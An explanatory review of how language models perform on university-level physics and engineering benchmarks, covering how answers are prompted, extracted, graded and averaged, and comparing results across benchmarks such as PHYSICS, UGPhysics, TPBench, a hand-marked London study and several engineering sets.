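# How reliably language models solve university-level physics problems, and how retrieval, prompting and grading change the results

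## What a physics benchmark score is made of

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of physics problems with stored answers, called reference answers. Researchers give the problems to language models and report the share that each model gets right. Most of the problems are closed-ended, meaning that each has one final answer, usually a number or a formula. A grader compares the model's answer with the reference answer. The grader can be a program that follows fixed rules, another language model, or a person. Since 2023, researchers have assembled benchmarks at every level from first-year mechanics to current research.

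Scores can differ greatly between research-level benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, *CritPt Benchmark*, with 35.7% on the original version of CritPt, another research-level set. According to the Yale physicist Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, GPT-6 Astra did no better on CritPt than an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 32%, so a difference between the two models does not explain the gap.

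### From problem to score

A short mechanics problem shows how many decisions go into one mark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) discusses one model's answer to the problem, which comes from PHYBench, a set of 500 questions ranging from high-school to Olympiad difficulty. Three identical balls sit on a smooth table, touching one another. A rope runs around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

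The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball to each lower ball makes an angle θ with the vertical, where cos θ = √(2/3). Three contact forces N support the top ball's weight P, so 3N cos θ = P and N = P/√6. Each contact also pushes a lower ball outwards with a horizontal force N sin θ = P/(3√2). Two straight stretches of rope, 60° apart, pull each lower ball inwards with a force 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Setting the outward and inward forces equal gives T = P/(3√6), or about 0.136 P.

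To test a model on a problem, an experimenter first puts the problem in a prompt. In *PHYSICS*, a benchmark of 1,297 problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box, using a formatting command that a program can find. Step-by-step working is called a chain of thought. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained the problem and instructions but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt includes some solved problems before the new one. An experimenter can also add retrieved material related to the problem, such as similar solved problems, formulas or papers. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues had each model write its own search query, then added the top five Google results to the question.

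The model then produces its working in word fragments called tokens. Developers train reasoning models to work at length before answering, and many of these models have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much of this work they do. On the original CritPt, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 32.9% at high effort, 35.7% at extra-high and 35.4% at maximum, according to Artificial Analysis. The score rose by almost three points from high to extra-high, but the small drop at maximum means little because, with 70 problems and five attempts at each, it amounts to one correct answer out of 350.

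A token limit can also cut off long solutions. Feng and colleagues found that two reasoning models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, frequently exceeded 10,240 tokens and so left answers unfinished. A zero on such a problem is partly due to the limit. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, lets reasoning models write as much as their developers permit. It also fixes the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. It uses 0 for ordinary models and usually 0.6 for reasoning models, so a reasoning model may reach a different answer on a second attempt.

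Some experimenters test agents, which are language models inside software that lets them use tools, such as a programming language or web search, over many steps. GPT-6 Astra had both tools when it scored 98%. The models on the original CritPt leaderboard ran without such software. For the revised edition, CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis gives models Python with scientific packages and at most 50 turns, but no internet access. A model scores zero on a problem if it runs out of turns without submitting an answer or if a safety filter blocks its answer.

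A program then has to find the answer in the response. Feng and colleagues' program looks for the box, puts fractions in a uniform format and, if the box contains a chain of implications, keeps only what follows the arrow. Such a program can't extract an answer from a response that gives the correct rope tension in its last sentence but doesn't box it.

The next step is to compare the model's answer with the reference answer, and the rope problem was misgraded here. PHYBench stores the tension as √6 P/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, since multiplying its numerator and denominator by √6 gives the stored form. PHYBench's grader, a program that measures how far apart two written expressions are, gave the answer no credit. A program that subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies would have found zero and marked the answer correct. Feng and colleagues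 used algebra software for this step, and a language model, GPT-4o, when the software failed to confirm a match.

None of these graders checks the working, so in a final-answer test a solution with two errors that cancel gets full marks, and a sound derivation with a slip in its last line gets none. The reference answer may also be wrong. The seven annotators who prepared the problems and solutions of *PHYSICS* were second- and third-year undergraduates, though a second annotator reviewed each problem.

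The last step, averaging, also involves judgment. If a model gets three parts of a five-part problem right, Feng and colleagues award 0.6, where an all-or-nothing rule would give 0. Benchmarks also differ in how they score models that cannot read images. Feng and colleagues tested these models only on the problems without figures, so their scores cover a different set of problems from those of other models. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test of general science and knowledge, Artificial Analysis sends them only the text of the 272 questions with images but counts all 1,000, so a model can lose marks on questions whose images it could not see.

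The choice of problems affects a score at least as much. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a private selection of 40 problems from CritPt v2 to its overall index, after dropping the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on all 70 problems but 50% on the selection.

### Why physics is harder to test than arithmetic

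Unlike the product of 17 and 24, the answer to a physics problem depends partly on what the solver decides to leave out. Sous uses the old joke about a physicist who is hired to help a dairy farm and begins by assuming a spherical cow to argue that most of physics is finding the idealization that keeps what matters. Even the rope problem requires a small decision of this kind. The reference answer, P/(3√6), holds only if the rope was snug but not under tension before the fourth ball was added. If the rope was already tight, the lower balls press against one another and the tension is higher. Most physicists would assume no initial tension without comment.

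Models do not always make the assumptions a physicist would. Feng and colleagues examined responses from three models and found cases where a model added conditions absent from the problem, and others where it overlooked an unstated physical principle. A benchmark writer who spells out every assumption leaves the model little to do but calculate, but leaving assumptions to the solver risks a problem with more than one defensible answer. Closed-ended benchmarks tend to spell out the assumptions, so they test the part of physics that comes after the modelling. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this about their own benchmark, noting that a concrete calculation with a checkable answer comes only late in a piece of research.

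A problem can also have more than one answer if it leaves a convention unclear. The work in an expanding gas is positive in some textbooks and negative in others, depending on whether "work" means work done by the gas or on it. Part of one CritPt problem is to compute the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a lattice of interacting quantum spins, to three decimal places with all the coupling strengths equal to 1. The original statement did not make clear whether those couplings multiply Pauli matrices or spin operators. A spin operator is half the corresponding Pauli matrix, and each term in the energy contains a product of two, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. Ansari and colleagues fixed this by writing the full formula into the problem. Chandra and colleagues, who discovered two unclear conventions only after their final runs, kept the problems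 and accepted answers under each convention that the agents had used. Both remedies are defensible, but each requires someone to notice the ambiguity.

Equivalent formulas, which caused the rope problem's zero, complicate grading in algebra too, but physicists also use different symbols for the same quantity. Chandra's group avoided both problems by assigning a value to every symbol, so that the agents had to return numbers. Physics problems also often come with a drawing, as 298 of the 1,297 in *PHYSICS* do. Feng and colleagues observed models misreading which objects in a diagram touch, an error that makes the final answer wrong but has little to do with mechanics or optics.

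### Levels of difficulty and the problem of prior exposure

"University-level" covers a wide range, and it helps to split it into four.

| Level | Usual source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | First-year courses | The distance that a ball thrown at 20 m/s and 45° travels over level ground |
| Upper-undergraduate | Later courses in quantum mechanics, electromagnetism and thermal physics | The shift in energy of a charged particle in a harmonic trap under a uniform electric field |
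| Graduate examination | PhD qualifying examinations | The temperature at which a gas of non-interacting bosons in a three-dimensional harmonic trap starts to condense |
| Research | New calculations by working physicists | The Page time, when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising, for a "black string" in a four-dimensional spacetime |

Human results help interpret scores at the two upper levels. Passing marks in qualifying examinations typically lie between 40% and 70%. Feng and colleagues gave human experts ten problems each, with adequate time, and the experts typically scored 70% to 80%. The solutions in Feng and colleagues' set average 5.4 steps, and about a quarter have more than ten. A model that scores 60% on such a set is therefore not obviously worse than a doctoral student who passes a qualifying examination.

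"Research-level" is easier to misread, because it suggests open questions but can also describe slow, specialized work with an existing method. The black-string problem from *TheoPhysEval* is a variation on a published calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to find or recall that work, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they become singular. One author of the published paper needed about a day. Chandra's group estimates that before modern agents only a few other experts could have done it, and that they would have needed several days. The label means much the same for CritPt, the benchmark presented in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). The research group Epoch AI describes its problems as similar to the original projects that a beginning researcher might take on.

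Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It can make even a hard problem a test of recall rather than problem-solving. Sets that draw on public textbooks and examinations run the greatest risk, so Ansari and colleagues put more weight on problems that experts wrote specifically for testing. New problems lower the risk but don't remove it. As far as its compilers knew, none of the answers in *TheoPhysEval* was public at the time of testing, but some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so a leak remains possible. Training data may also contain a published formula that a new problem requires, but that is hardly a defect in the test, because a physicist would look the formula up.

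### Three ways of counting correct answers

Because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, researchers often run each problem several times. They then have a choice of what to count. With k attempts at every problem:

- mean@k is the share of all attempts that are correct;
- pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt;
- all-k accuracy is the share of problems with k correct attempts out of k.

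If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its expected mean@4 is 80%. The chance of four failures in a row is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so pass@4 is 99.8%. The chance of four successes in a row is 0.8⁴, so all-4 accuracy is 41%. The model's reported score could therefore be 41%, 80% or 99.8%, depending on the metric. The labels can also be confusing, since Artificial Analysis uses "pass@1" for an average over repeated attempts, which is the same as mean@k, and "pass^5" for all-5 accuracy.

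The most relevant score depends on how the reader plans to use the model. Mean@k is the accuracy to expect when someone asks once and accepts the answer. A high pass@k is useful to someone who can recognize the correct answer among four candidates or has a way to check them. All-k accuracy matters most when the same kind of calculation runs repeatedly and nobody checks the results.

Attempts at real problems are rarely so independent. If a model always solves 80% of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, its mean@4, pass@4 and all-4 accuracy are all 80%, and more attempts would not raise them. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this pattern on 100 questions from UGPhysics, an undergraduate benchmark. In the first marking by Ansari and colleagues, before any corrections, its mean@4 was 83% and its pass@4 was 85%. If its attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every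 problem, its pass@4 would have been 99.9%. Of the 68 attempts that the grader rejected, 60 were on 15 questions where it rejected all four. Either the model could not solve those questions or something was wrong with the questions, the reference answers or the grader, and more attempts could not show which.

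## Scores on undergraduate courses and graduate examinations

Early versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT could solve an ordinary course problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, summarize two tests from that period. In one, ChatGPT solved a problem about a mass sliding down a circular track in five of ten runs. In the other, from 2023, it solved 10 of 16 problems that supplied every number needed, but only 2 of 24 that required it to estimate some.

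SciBench, a benchmark of college textbook problems, also dates from 2023. Feng and colleagues list 295 problems in it, with solutions that average 2.8 steps, about half as many steps as in their own benchmark, PHYSICS. They took the PHYSICS problems from PhD qualifying examinations because models already did fairly well on the school-level and multiple-choice questions that made up most earlier benchmarks.

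### Qualifying examinations in March 2025

Feng and colleagues published scores for 33 models in March 2025. The best was o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released in January, which scored 59.9% on the 1,000 test problems and 55.0% on the other 297, which the researchers had randomly set aside for developing models. On the test problems, DeepSeek-R1 followed with 44.3%, then OpenAI's o1-mini with 43.6%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 38.4%, GPT-4o with 36.7% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 34.7%. All the models scored below the 70% to 80% that human experts typically scored.

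OpenAI's best score rose by 23 points in the eight months between the releases of GPT-4o, in May 2024, and o3-mini. Part of that rise may come from the choice of problems, because GPT-4o also had to answer the ones with figures and o3-mini did not. The scores of o1-mini and o3-mini are easier to compare because both models received only text. Of the two, o3-mini scored 16 points higher and came out four months later.

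Twenty of the 28 open-weight models scored below 20%, but the lowest scores may understate the models' ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 1.0%, while a model from the same family with about a fifth as many parameters got 16.4%. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 6.8% here and 32% on UGPhysics, the undergraduate benchmark. A lack of physics knowledge is unlikely to explain either gap. Unfinished solutions, or final answers that the extraction program failed to find, would produce the same pattern.

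o3-mini did best in quantum mechanics (66.0%) and electromagnetism (64.9%), and worst in atomic physics (52.4%) and optics (51.5%). Optics was also GPT-4o's weakest topic, at 23.4%. Figures can't fully explain the low optics scores, because o3-mini was given none. Optics also has the fewest problems of the six topics (158), so chance alone can move a score by several points. DeepSeek-R1 did worst in atomic physics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in classical mechanics.

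Feng and colleagues also read solutions by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Besides the faulty assumptions described earlier, they found slips in long symbolic calculations, even where the approach was sound. Asking a model to review its own work generally raised scores, as did adding search results to the question, but neither brought the models up to the experts' level.

### Undergraduate problems by subject and skill

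*UGPhysics* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,520 problems from Chinese-language undergraduate exercise books, along with English translations, for a total of 11,040 test items. It leaves out proofs, estimates and problems with images, and splits multi-part problems into self-contained ones. Of the 31 models tested, o1-mini scored highest, at 49.8%. GPT-4o scored 38.7%, and 15 models scored below 20%.

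These scores are close to the same models' scores on PHYSICS, which is odd because PHYSICS uses doctoral examination problems and these are undergraduate exercises. The scoring rules probably explain some of the similarity. Feng and colleagues give partial credit for multi-part answers, while Xu and colleagues, whose problems have 1.34 answers on average, give credit only if every part is right. Comparing the two benchmarks therefore can't show how much harder qualifying examinations are than undergraduate exercises.

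Every problem is in both English and Chinese, so comparing a model's two scores shows how much the language affects its results. Language made almost no difference for o1-mini, which scored 50.0% in English and 49.6% in Chinese. Llama 3.3 fell from 35.9% in English to 26.1% in Chinese. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the small amount of Chinese text in the training data of Meta's Llama models.

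GPT-4o also labelled each problem with the main skill it requires. Recall problems cover definitions, units and basic formulas. Derivation problems involve working from known laws towards a new relation. The table gives scores on the English versions and omits 206 problems that fitted none of the four skills.

| Main skill | Problems | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | o1-mini (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
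| Knowledge recall | 584 | 63.4% | 69.2% |
| Applying laws | 1,957 | 42.5% | 53.6% |
| Practical application | 553 | 34.5% | 47.9% |
| Mathematical derivation | 2,220 | 31.4% | 42.2% |

The reasoning model leads by six points on recall and by 11 to 13 points on everything else. This is roughly what you would expect if training a model to work at length helps it carry out calculations but adds little to its knowledge.

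Training on more mathematics helped much less. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics scored 39.5%, against 36.2% for its general-purpose counterpart. On mathematics tests, such specialization usually adds around ten points or more. When human annotators sorted 100 of o1-mini's wrong answers by cause, the main categories were flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and wrongly applied laws. Calculation slips make up a larger share of errors in mathematics. However, Xu and colleagues capped o1-mini's output at 8,192 tokens, and a solution that exceeded the cap could come back empty.

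Scores vary by subject partly because the subjects require different skills. On problems in English, o1-mini scored 64.0% in semiconductor physics, 58.6% in atomic physics, 50.0% in quantum mechanics and 41.9% in electrodynamics. Atomic physics, which here includes nuclear and particle physics, has many recall problems (23%) and few derivations (15%). In theoretical mechanics, which covers the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian methods, 70% of the problems are derivations. The mathematical Qwen model scored 36.4% there, compared with 42.2% in ordinary classical mechanics.

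Geometrical optics doesn't fit this explanation. Given its score on each skill, o1-mini should have scored about 51% on that subject's mix of problems, but it scored 28% in English and 31% in Chinese. With only 58 problems (16 and 18 correct), these percentages are imprecise, but the shortfall is large. The model may have mishandled sign conventions for lenses and mirrors, or layouts that a student would normally see in a diagram. A few wrong reference answers would also affect the score noticeably in so small a set.

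### One set of problems at five levels

Grading easy and hard problems by the same method shows the effect of difficulty more clearly. *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 57 problems at five levels of difficulty. In one undergraduate problem, a photon of given energy scatters off an electron at rest, and the model must find the photon's new angular frequency. The model writes its answer as a short Python function, and a program compares the function's output with that of the reference solution for several inputs. None of the problems comes from a public collection, which lowers the risk that a model saw them in training.

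Each model attempted each problem five times, and the table shows mean@5.

| Level | Problems | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy undergraduate | 8 | 75% | 85% | 95% | 97% |
| Undergraduate | 13 | 86% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Easy graduate | 11 | 25% | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| Graduate | 14 | 9% | 34% | 49% | 57% |
| Research | 11 | 0% | 18% | 7% | 15% |

Chung and colleagues ran o1 and o3-mini at high reasoning effort. GPT-4o, the leading model when they started the project, solved few problems beyond undergraduate level. On the easy graduate problems, o3-mini scored 62 points more than GPT-4o, which was eight months older. This is better evidence of fast progress than the rise in scores on PHYSICS, because all the models attempted the same problems.

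Each level contains few problems, however, so a single graduate problem changes the score by about seven percentage points. GPT-4o probably scored higher on the second level than on the first because of which problems happened to be assigned to each. Extra attempts helped o3-mini only slightly at graduate level, where it solved nine of the 14 problems at least once in five attempts.

Benchmarks clearly differ in what they call "undergraduate". GPT-4o scored 75% and 86% on the two undergraduate levels of Chung and colleagues' benchmark but 38.7% on UGPhysics. Some of the difference must come from the problems themselves, and some may come from the answers, since Chung and colleagues accepted only problems with unambiguous answers that a program could easily check.

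### Hand-marked solutions at University College London

All the scores so far depend on final answers. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Navaz and colleagues (2026) had people mark complete solutions against a mark scheme, as in a university examination. Their first set had 30 questions, ten each in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. In each subject, two questions required an explanation and eight required a calculation.

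The researchers typed each question into the model's public web page. Their prompt told the model to act as a top physics student and work step by step, and gave the marks available. They collected three solutions per question, each in a fresh conversation. A valid alternative method earned full credit, but a correct final value that the model had forced through faulty steps earned nothing. In the first round, the markers graded one solution in full and scanned the other two for key steps and results. If they found an error, they marked all three in full. In the later rounds, they marked every solution twice.

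| Model | Solutions collected | Questions | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nov–Dec 2024 | 30 | 85.2% | 85.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nov–Dec 2024 | 30 | 85.2% | 87.5% | 74.6% |
| o1 | Nov–Dec 2024 | 30 | 90.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Jan–Feb 2025 | 30 | 94.9% | 98.2% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Jan–Feb 2025 | 30 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 89.0% |
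| o3-mini (high effort) | Jan–Feb 2025 | 30 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nov–Dec 2025 | 18 | 96.2% | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 18 | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Nov–Dec 2025 | 18 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 18 | 100% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

Electromagnetism appears to be the models' weak subject, which Donaldson and colleagues attribute mainly to poor spatial reasoning, but the marks support a narrower explanation. One question, worth 11 of the 88 marks in electromagnetism, involved a circuit that a solver could not reconstruct from the text. The models in the first four rows of the table scored only 12% to 15% on it because they put resistors on the wrong branches or invented junctions. This question accounts for about half of the marks that o1 lost in the subject. On another question, about induction, nearly every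 model got 10 marks out of 11 on every attempt, losing only the mark for the direction of the current, which requires the right-hand rule. On a third, models lost marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, a requirement the researchers call a peculiarity of the mark scheme.

The second round used 18 of the original 30 questions and left out the hard circuit question, which explains some of the rise in electromagnetism scores between the two rounds. On the same 18 questions, the leading models of early 2025 had already scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 94.6%, so GPT-5.1's 98.0%, a loss of three marks out of 147, was a gain of at most about three points. The models now lose too few marks for the test to rank them, but the results show that by late 2025 they could write out derivations that satisfied an examiner on standard questions in these three subjects.

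A third set tested whether models could read diagrams, using 15 new questions that could not be solved without their figures. Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics, where the figures were Feynman diagrams of particle interactions. GPT-5.1 scored between 94% and 96% in all three subjects. One question reused the earlier circuit, this time as an image. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved it every time, while GPT-5.1 made small mistakes about how the parts were connected. In one mechanics question, the figure showed a horizontal force on a block on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took the force to be parallel to the slope, which is more common in textbooks, and so did the wrong calculation.

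Donaldson and colleagues also tested the models as markers. Each model received the mark scheme and GPT-4o's solutions to the 18 questions, and the researchers compared its marks with a human's. In March 2025, the average difference ranged from 11 percentage points for o3-mini to 21 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most models were far too generous. A straight line fitted to o1's marks implies that a solution the human gave zero would still have received about 88% from o1. In January 2026, the average difference was between 8 and 13 points, with Gemini 3.0 Pro closest to the human. Newer models may explain the smaller differences, but so may a change in procedure, from marking three solutions to a question together to marking them one at a time.

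The early trial also tested marking without the mark scheme. Donaldson and colleagues report that this severely degraded the marking, although in their figures the average difference from the human marks shrank for o1 and both Gemini models and grew for GPT-4o and o3-mini.

On handwritten work, the models that could read images marked perfect scripts almost exactly as the human did, but matched the human less closely on flawed ones. One student used 0.16 m for a plate separation of 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and gave four marks out of five, while the human marker gave one. Donaldson and colleagues point out that another human might have marked it differently, and without a second marker it is hard to know how much of the disagreement is due to model error.

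### A whole introductory textbook

A much larger test in July 2026, two months after the London study, seemed to give less favourable results. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026) used 1,203 end-of-chapter problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard first-year textbook by Halliday, Resnick and Walker. The model solved 90% of the problems overall, including 96% of those with only text and 79% of those with a figure or table. By the textbook's difficulty ratings, it solved 94% of easy problems, 88% of medium ones and 84% of hard ones.

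They tested only OpenAI's o4-mini, in its April 2025 version, at medium reasoning effort. They chose it partly for its low price, and decided to report on it before turning to GPT-5, which came out soon afterwards. Their abstract refers to "state-of-the-art LLMs", but the results are for a small model that was already 15 months old.

The model attempted each problem five times, and GPT-5 graded the 6,015 solutions against the book's answers. Bralin and Rebello checked 600 of these grades and found 14 wrong, or 2.3%. That error rate is large compared with the model's 4% failure rate on text-only problems. If most of the errors were correct answers marked wrong, the model's true failure rate on those problems may be about half the reported one.

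The decline with difficulty is statistically solid, with the odds of success on a medium problem about half those on an easy one. Its cause is less clear because the analysis pools text-only problems with problems that have figures. If harder problems have figures more often, some of the decline is due to the format.

The model's accuracy on problems with figures varied by chapter. It solved all of those on gravitation, but its accuracy was 46% on those about motion in a straight line and 17% on those in the first chapter on waves. Each of these chapters has only seven to ten such problems, so the percentages are rough.

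There is little real conflict with the London results. OpenAI released o4-mini between the two main rounds of that study, and it performed much like the first-round models, which were strong on text and weaker where the solution depended on a figure. The near-perfect marks came from models released at the end of 2025. The marking also differed, since a London solution with a slip in the last line kept most of its marks, while Bralin and Rebello gave none for a wrong final answer. The London study used only eighteen questions from three subjects, which is weak evidence for a claim about all of undergraduate physics.

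### Topics and skills that lagged

The earlier study by Bralin and Rebello suggested that later chapters were harder for models. They gave o3-mini 408 text-only problems from the first volume of the same textbook, without instructions, and counted a problem as solved only if all five attempts were correct. The model solved 94% by this measure. It solved every problem in several mechanics chapters, but only 22 of 29 in the second chapter on waves and 14 of 16 in the chapter on entropy.

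Some of the failures were oversights. One problem gives a particle's acceleration at two moments in its counterclockwise circular motion. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the particle has made either a quarter turn or three quarters of a turn, and their directions show that it was three quarters. The model considered only the quarter turn. In another solution it set up the collision of two neutron stars correctly but took a square root incorrectly, so its speed was too low by a factor of about 30. A third failure is more debatable, because the problem gives one pressure as a gauge pressure, measured relative to the atmosphere, and doesn't say which kind the second pressure is. In four attempts the model treated the second as an absolute pressure and matched the book's answer. In the fifth it treated it as a gauge pressure and got a different answer.

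The weakness in waves and thermodynamics did not clearly reappear in the 2026 study, where o4-mini averaged 93% in thermodynamics, the highest of six topic groups, and 89% in oscillations and waves. Each group's average has an uncertainty of about six points, so the ranking is weak evidence of real differences between topics.

Optics is the subject most likely to be a real weak spot, at least for the older models. It was the lowest-scoring subject for o3-mini and GPT-4o on PHYSICS, and geometrical optics was the lowest for o1-mini among the UGPhysics subjects discussed above. Optics was also the lowest group for o4-mini in the textbook, at 87%. None of these results would be convincing alone, and none involves a model released after April 2025. The London study did not cover optics as a subject, so its high marks do not show whether newer models still have this weakness.

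GPT-5.6 Sol's uncorrected score of 83% is more informative about derivations. The model got this score at high reasoning effort on the 100 UGPhysics questions in the September 2026 audit by Ansari and colleagues. About 40% of UGPhysics problems are derivations. If the 100 questions had the same mix, and every rejected attempt was on a derivation, the model would still have scored about 58% on derivations. The best model of early 2025 scored 42% in English and 45% in Chinese. The true figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably well above 58%, since the rejections are unlikely to have all been on derivations or to have all been the model's fault.

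The same score is almost no evidence of how well a model handles geometrical optics, because only about 1% of UGPhysics questions cover that subject. It also doesn't measure performance on questions with figures, which UGPhysics leaves out. For questions with figures, the best results here are the London study's scores of 94% to 100% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, based on 15 questions.

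## Engineering problems and problems that need a diagram

Engineering problems use the same laws as physics problems, but the solver usually has to collect more information before calculating. A material's strength may come from a table, a safety factor from a building code and a length from a drawing, often in mixed units. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,760 text-only engineering problems, gives the example of a drone that must fly 6 km at 30 km/h on an 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery. It draws 180 W on the flat second half of the route and 20% more on the uphill first half. The flight takes 12 minutes and uses 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours. The battery holds 8 × 11.1 = 88.8 watt-hours, which is enough. The only physics here is that energy is power multiplied by time, and most of the work is converting units.

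Design tasks are harder to mark because a grader has no single reference answer to compare responses with. For example, many designs for a drone delivery service could balance range, payload and cost acceptably.

### A beam whose loads are only in the drawing

*SoM-1K* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,065 problems on the strength of materials, the study of how bars, shafts and beams deform and fail under load. In one problem, a beam shaped like a circular tube rests on a support at each end. The tube's inner diameter is 7/10 of its outer diameter, and the material can safely bear a stress of 160 MPa. The task is to find both diameters. Only the figure gives the beam's length and the loads on it.

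The beam has a span l and carries a force P at its middle and a uniform load q per metre. The bending moment is greatest at mid-span, where M = Pl/4 + ql²/8 = 37.5 kN·m. The greatest stress in the tube is 32M/[πD³(1 − 0.7⁴)]. Setting this equal to 160 N/mm², with M = 37.5 million N·mm, gives D³ ≈ 3.14 million mm³ and D ≈ 146.5 mm. The textbook rounds D up to 147 mm and gives d = 103 mm.

Without the figure, a solver can only derive a formula for D in terms of M. Misreading the figure is worse, because the answer still looks complete. If a model took the span to be twice its true length, it would calculate M as two to four times its true value and make the tube 26% to 59% too wide, even if its mechanics were correct.

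### Scores on engineering benchmarks

Wan and colleagues tested eight models on these problems in 2025. They collected five answers to each problem, took the majority answer, and had human experts mark it, giving credit only if both the reasoning and the result were right. Alibaba's Qwen-plus came first with 56.6%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 52.4% and ByteDance's Doubao with 48.5%. In 86% of the problems, the solver can find the forces from balance alone, without considering how the structure deforms, so advanced theory can't explain the low scores.

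EngiBench divides its problems into three levels. Most of the 16 models scored between 70% and 90% on the first level, which needs one step and a standard formula. On the second, which needs several steps, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 80%, while some small models scored below 40%. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote these problems to find out what limited the models' scores. When the problem included the necessary formulas and constants, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 2.4, evidently because it had already learned most of the formulas.

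The third level has 43 open-ended tasks from modelling competitions. Language models scored the answers against an expert rubric, and people then reviewed the scores. The best models came close to 7 out of 10, compared with 8.74 for humans. These models were fairly good at picking out relevant information, but weaker at applying engineering knowledge and allowing for uncertainty. The human score came from award-winning competition entries and top students, so it is a high standard. Winning entries also served as the reference solutions, which may have favoured the humans further.

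Another way to mark designs is to test them in a simulator. *EngIntervene* (2026) lists BuildArena, a benchmark in which agents build structures in a physics simulator. A structure that stands up under load can pass even if nobody has thought of it before.

Other engineering sets rely more on images:

- Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *EEE-Bench*, tested 17 models on 2,860 problems in electrical and electronic engineering. Average scores ranged from 19% to 47%, according to Wan and colleagues.
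- *MechReason* (2026) has 12,000 questions drawn from mechanical engineering papers, many of which require several images to be read together. The best model scored 62.9%.
- Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, tested two models on 696 problems in dynamics, thermodynamics, fluid mechanics, heat transfer and mechanics of materials.

The scores in the last of these depend heavily on the marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 8.0 out of 10 when a model grader scored eight stages of each solution in one pass and averaged them. It got less than 4 in every subject when the grader judged each stage separately and a formula then scaled each stage's score by the scores of the stages it depended on. Scaling alone would lower the average to 4.2 for a single chain of eight stages that each scored 8 out of 10. The effect would be smaller in this scheme because its stages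 branch, but a score below 4 still doesn't mean that the model got fewer than 40% of the problems right.

### Environmental calculations that a computer runs

Strong models do much better when a problem needs no figure and has only one answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) reports results on 436 calculations from 13 textbooks, mostly about the atmosphere. It excludes problems that depended on figures or outside data, and those with several defensible answers.

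As in TPBench, the model answers with a short Python function, which the researchers run. A problem counts as solved only if every requested quantity is within 5% of the reference answer.

The reference answers also come from programs. A model wrote each program from the problem text alone. The researchers accepted a value only if models from three developers derived it independently. If the textbook had a solution, the value also had to match it, unless the disagreement revealed a misprint. An automatic check rejected programs that had the answer typed in or didn't use their inputs, and a human expert then reworked every calculation.

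Textbook problems often supply the formula the student is meant to use. Ran and colleagues removed such formulas, along with constants a solver should know, and kept each edit only if the answer could still be derived from the remaining text. They compared four models on the original and edited versions of the 169 affected problems. The strongest model's score fell by 1.8 points, while the score of a model with nine billion parameters fell by 18.5. This agrees with the EngiBench result that supplied formulas mainly help weaker models.

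On the final problems, GPT-5.5 with reasoning enabled scored 97.6%, the best of 16 model configurations, and Qwen-2.5-72B scored lowest with 41.1%. Writing code made little difference to the overall accuracy of models that could program, but it helped with equations that must be solved by repeated approximation. In one type of problem, a particle's diameter depends on a correction that depends on the diameter. Models often stopped after one substitution when they worked in prose, but the code they wrote repeated the calculation until the value settled.

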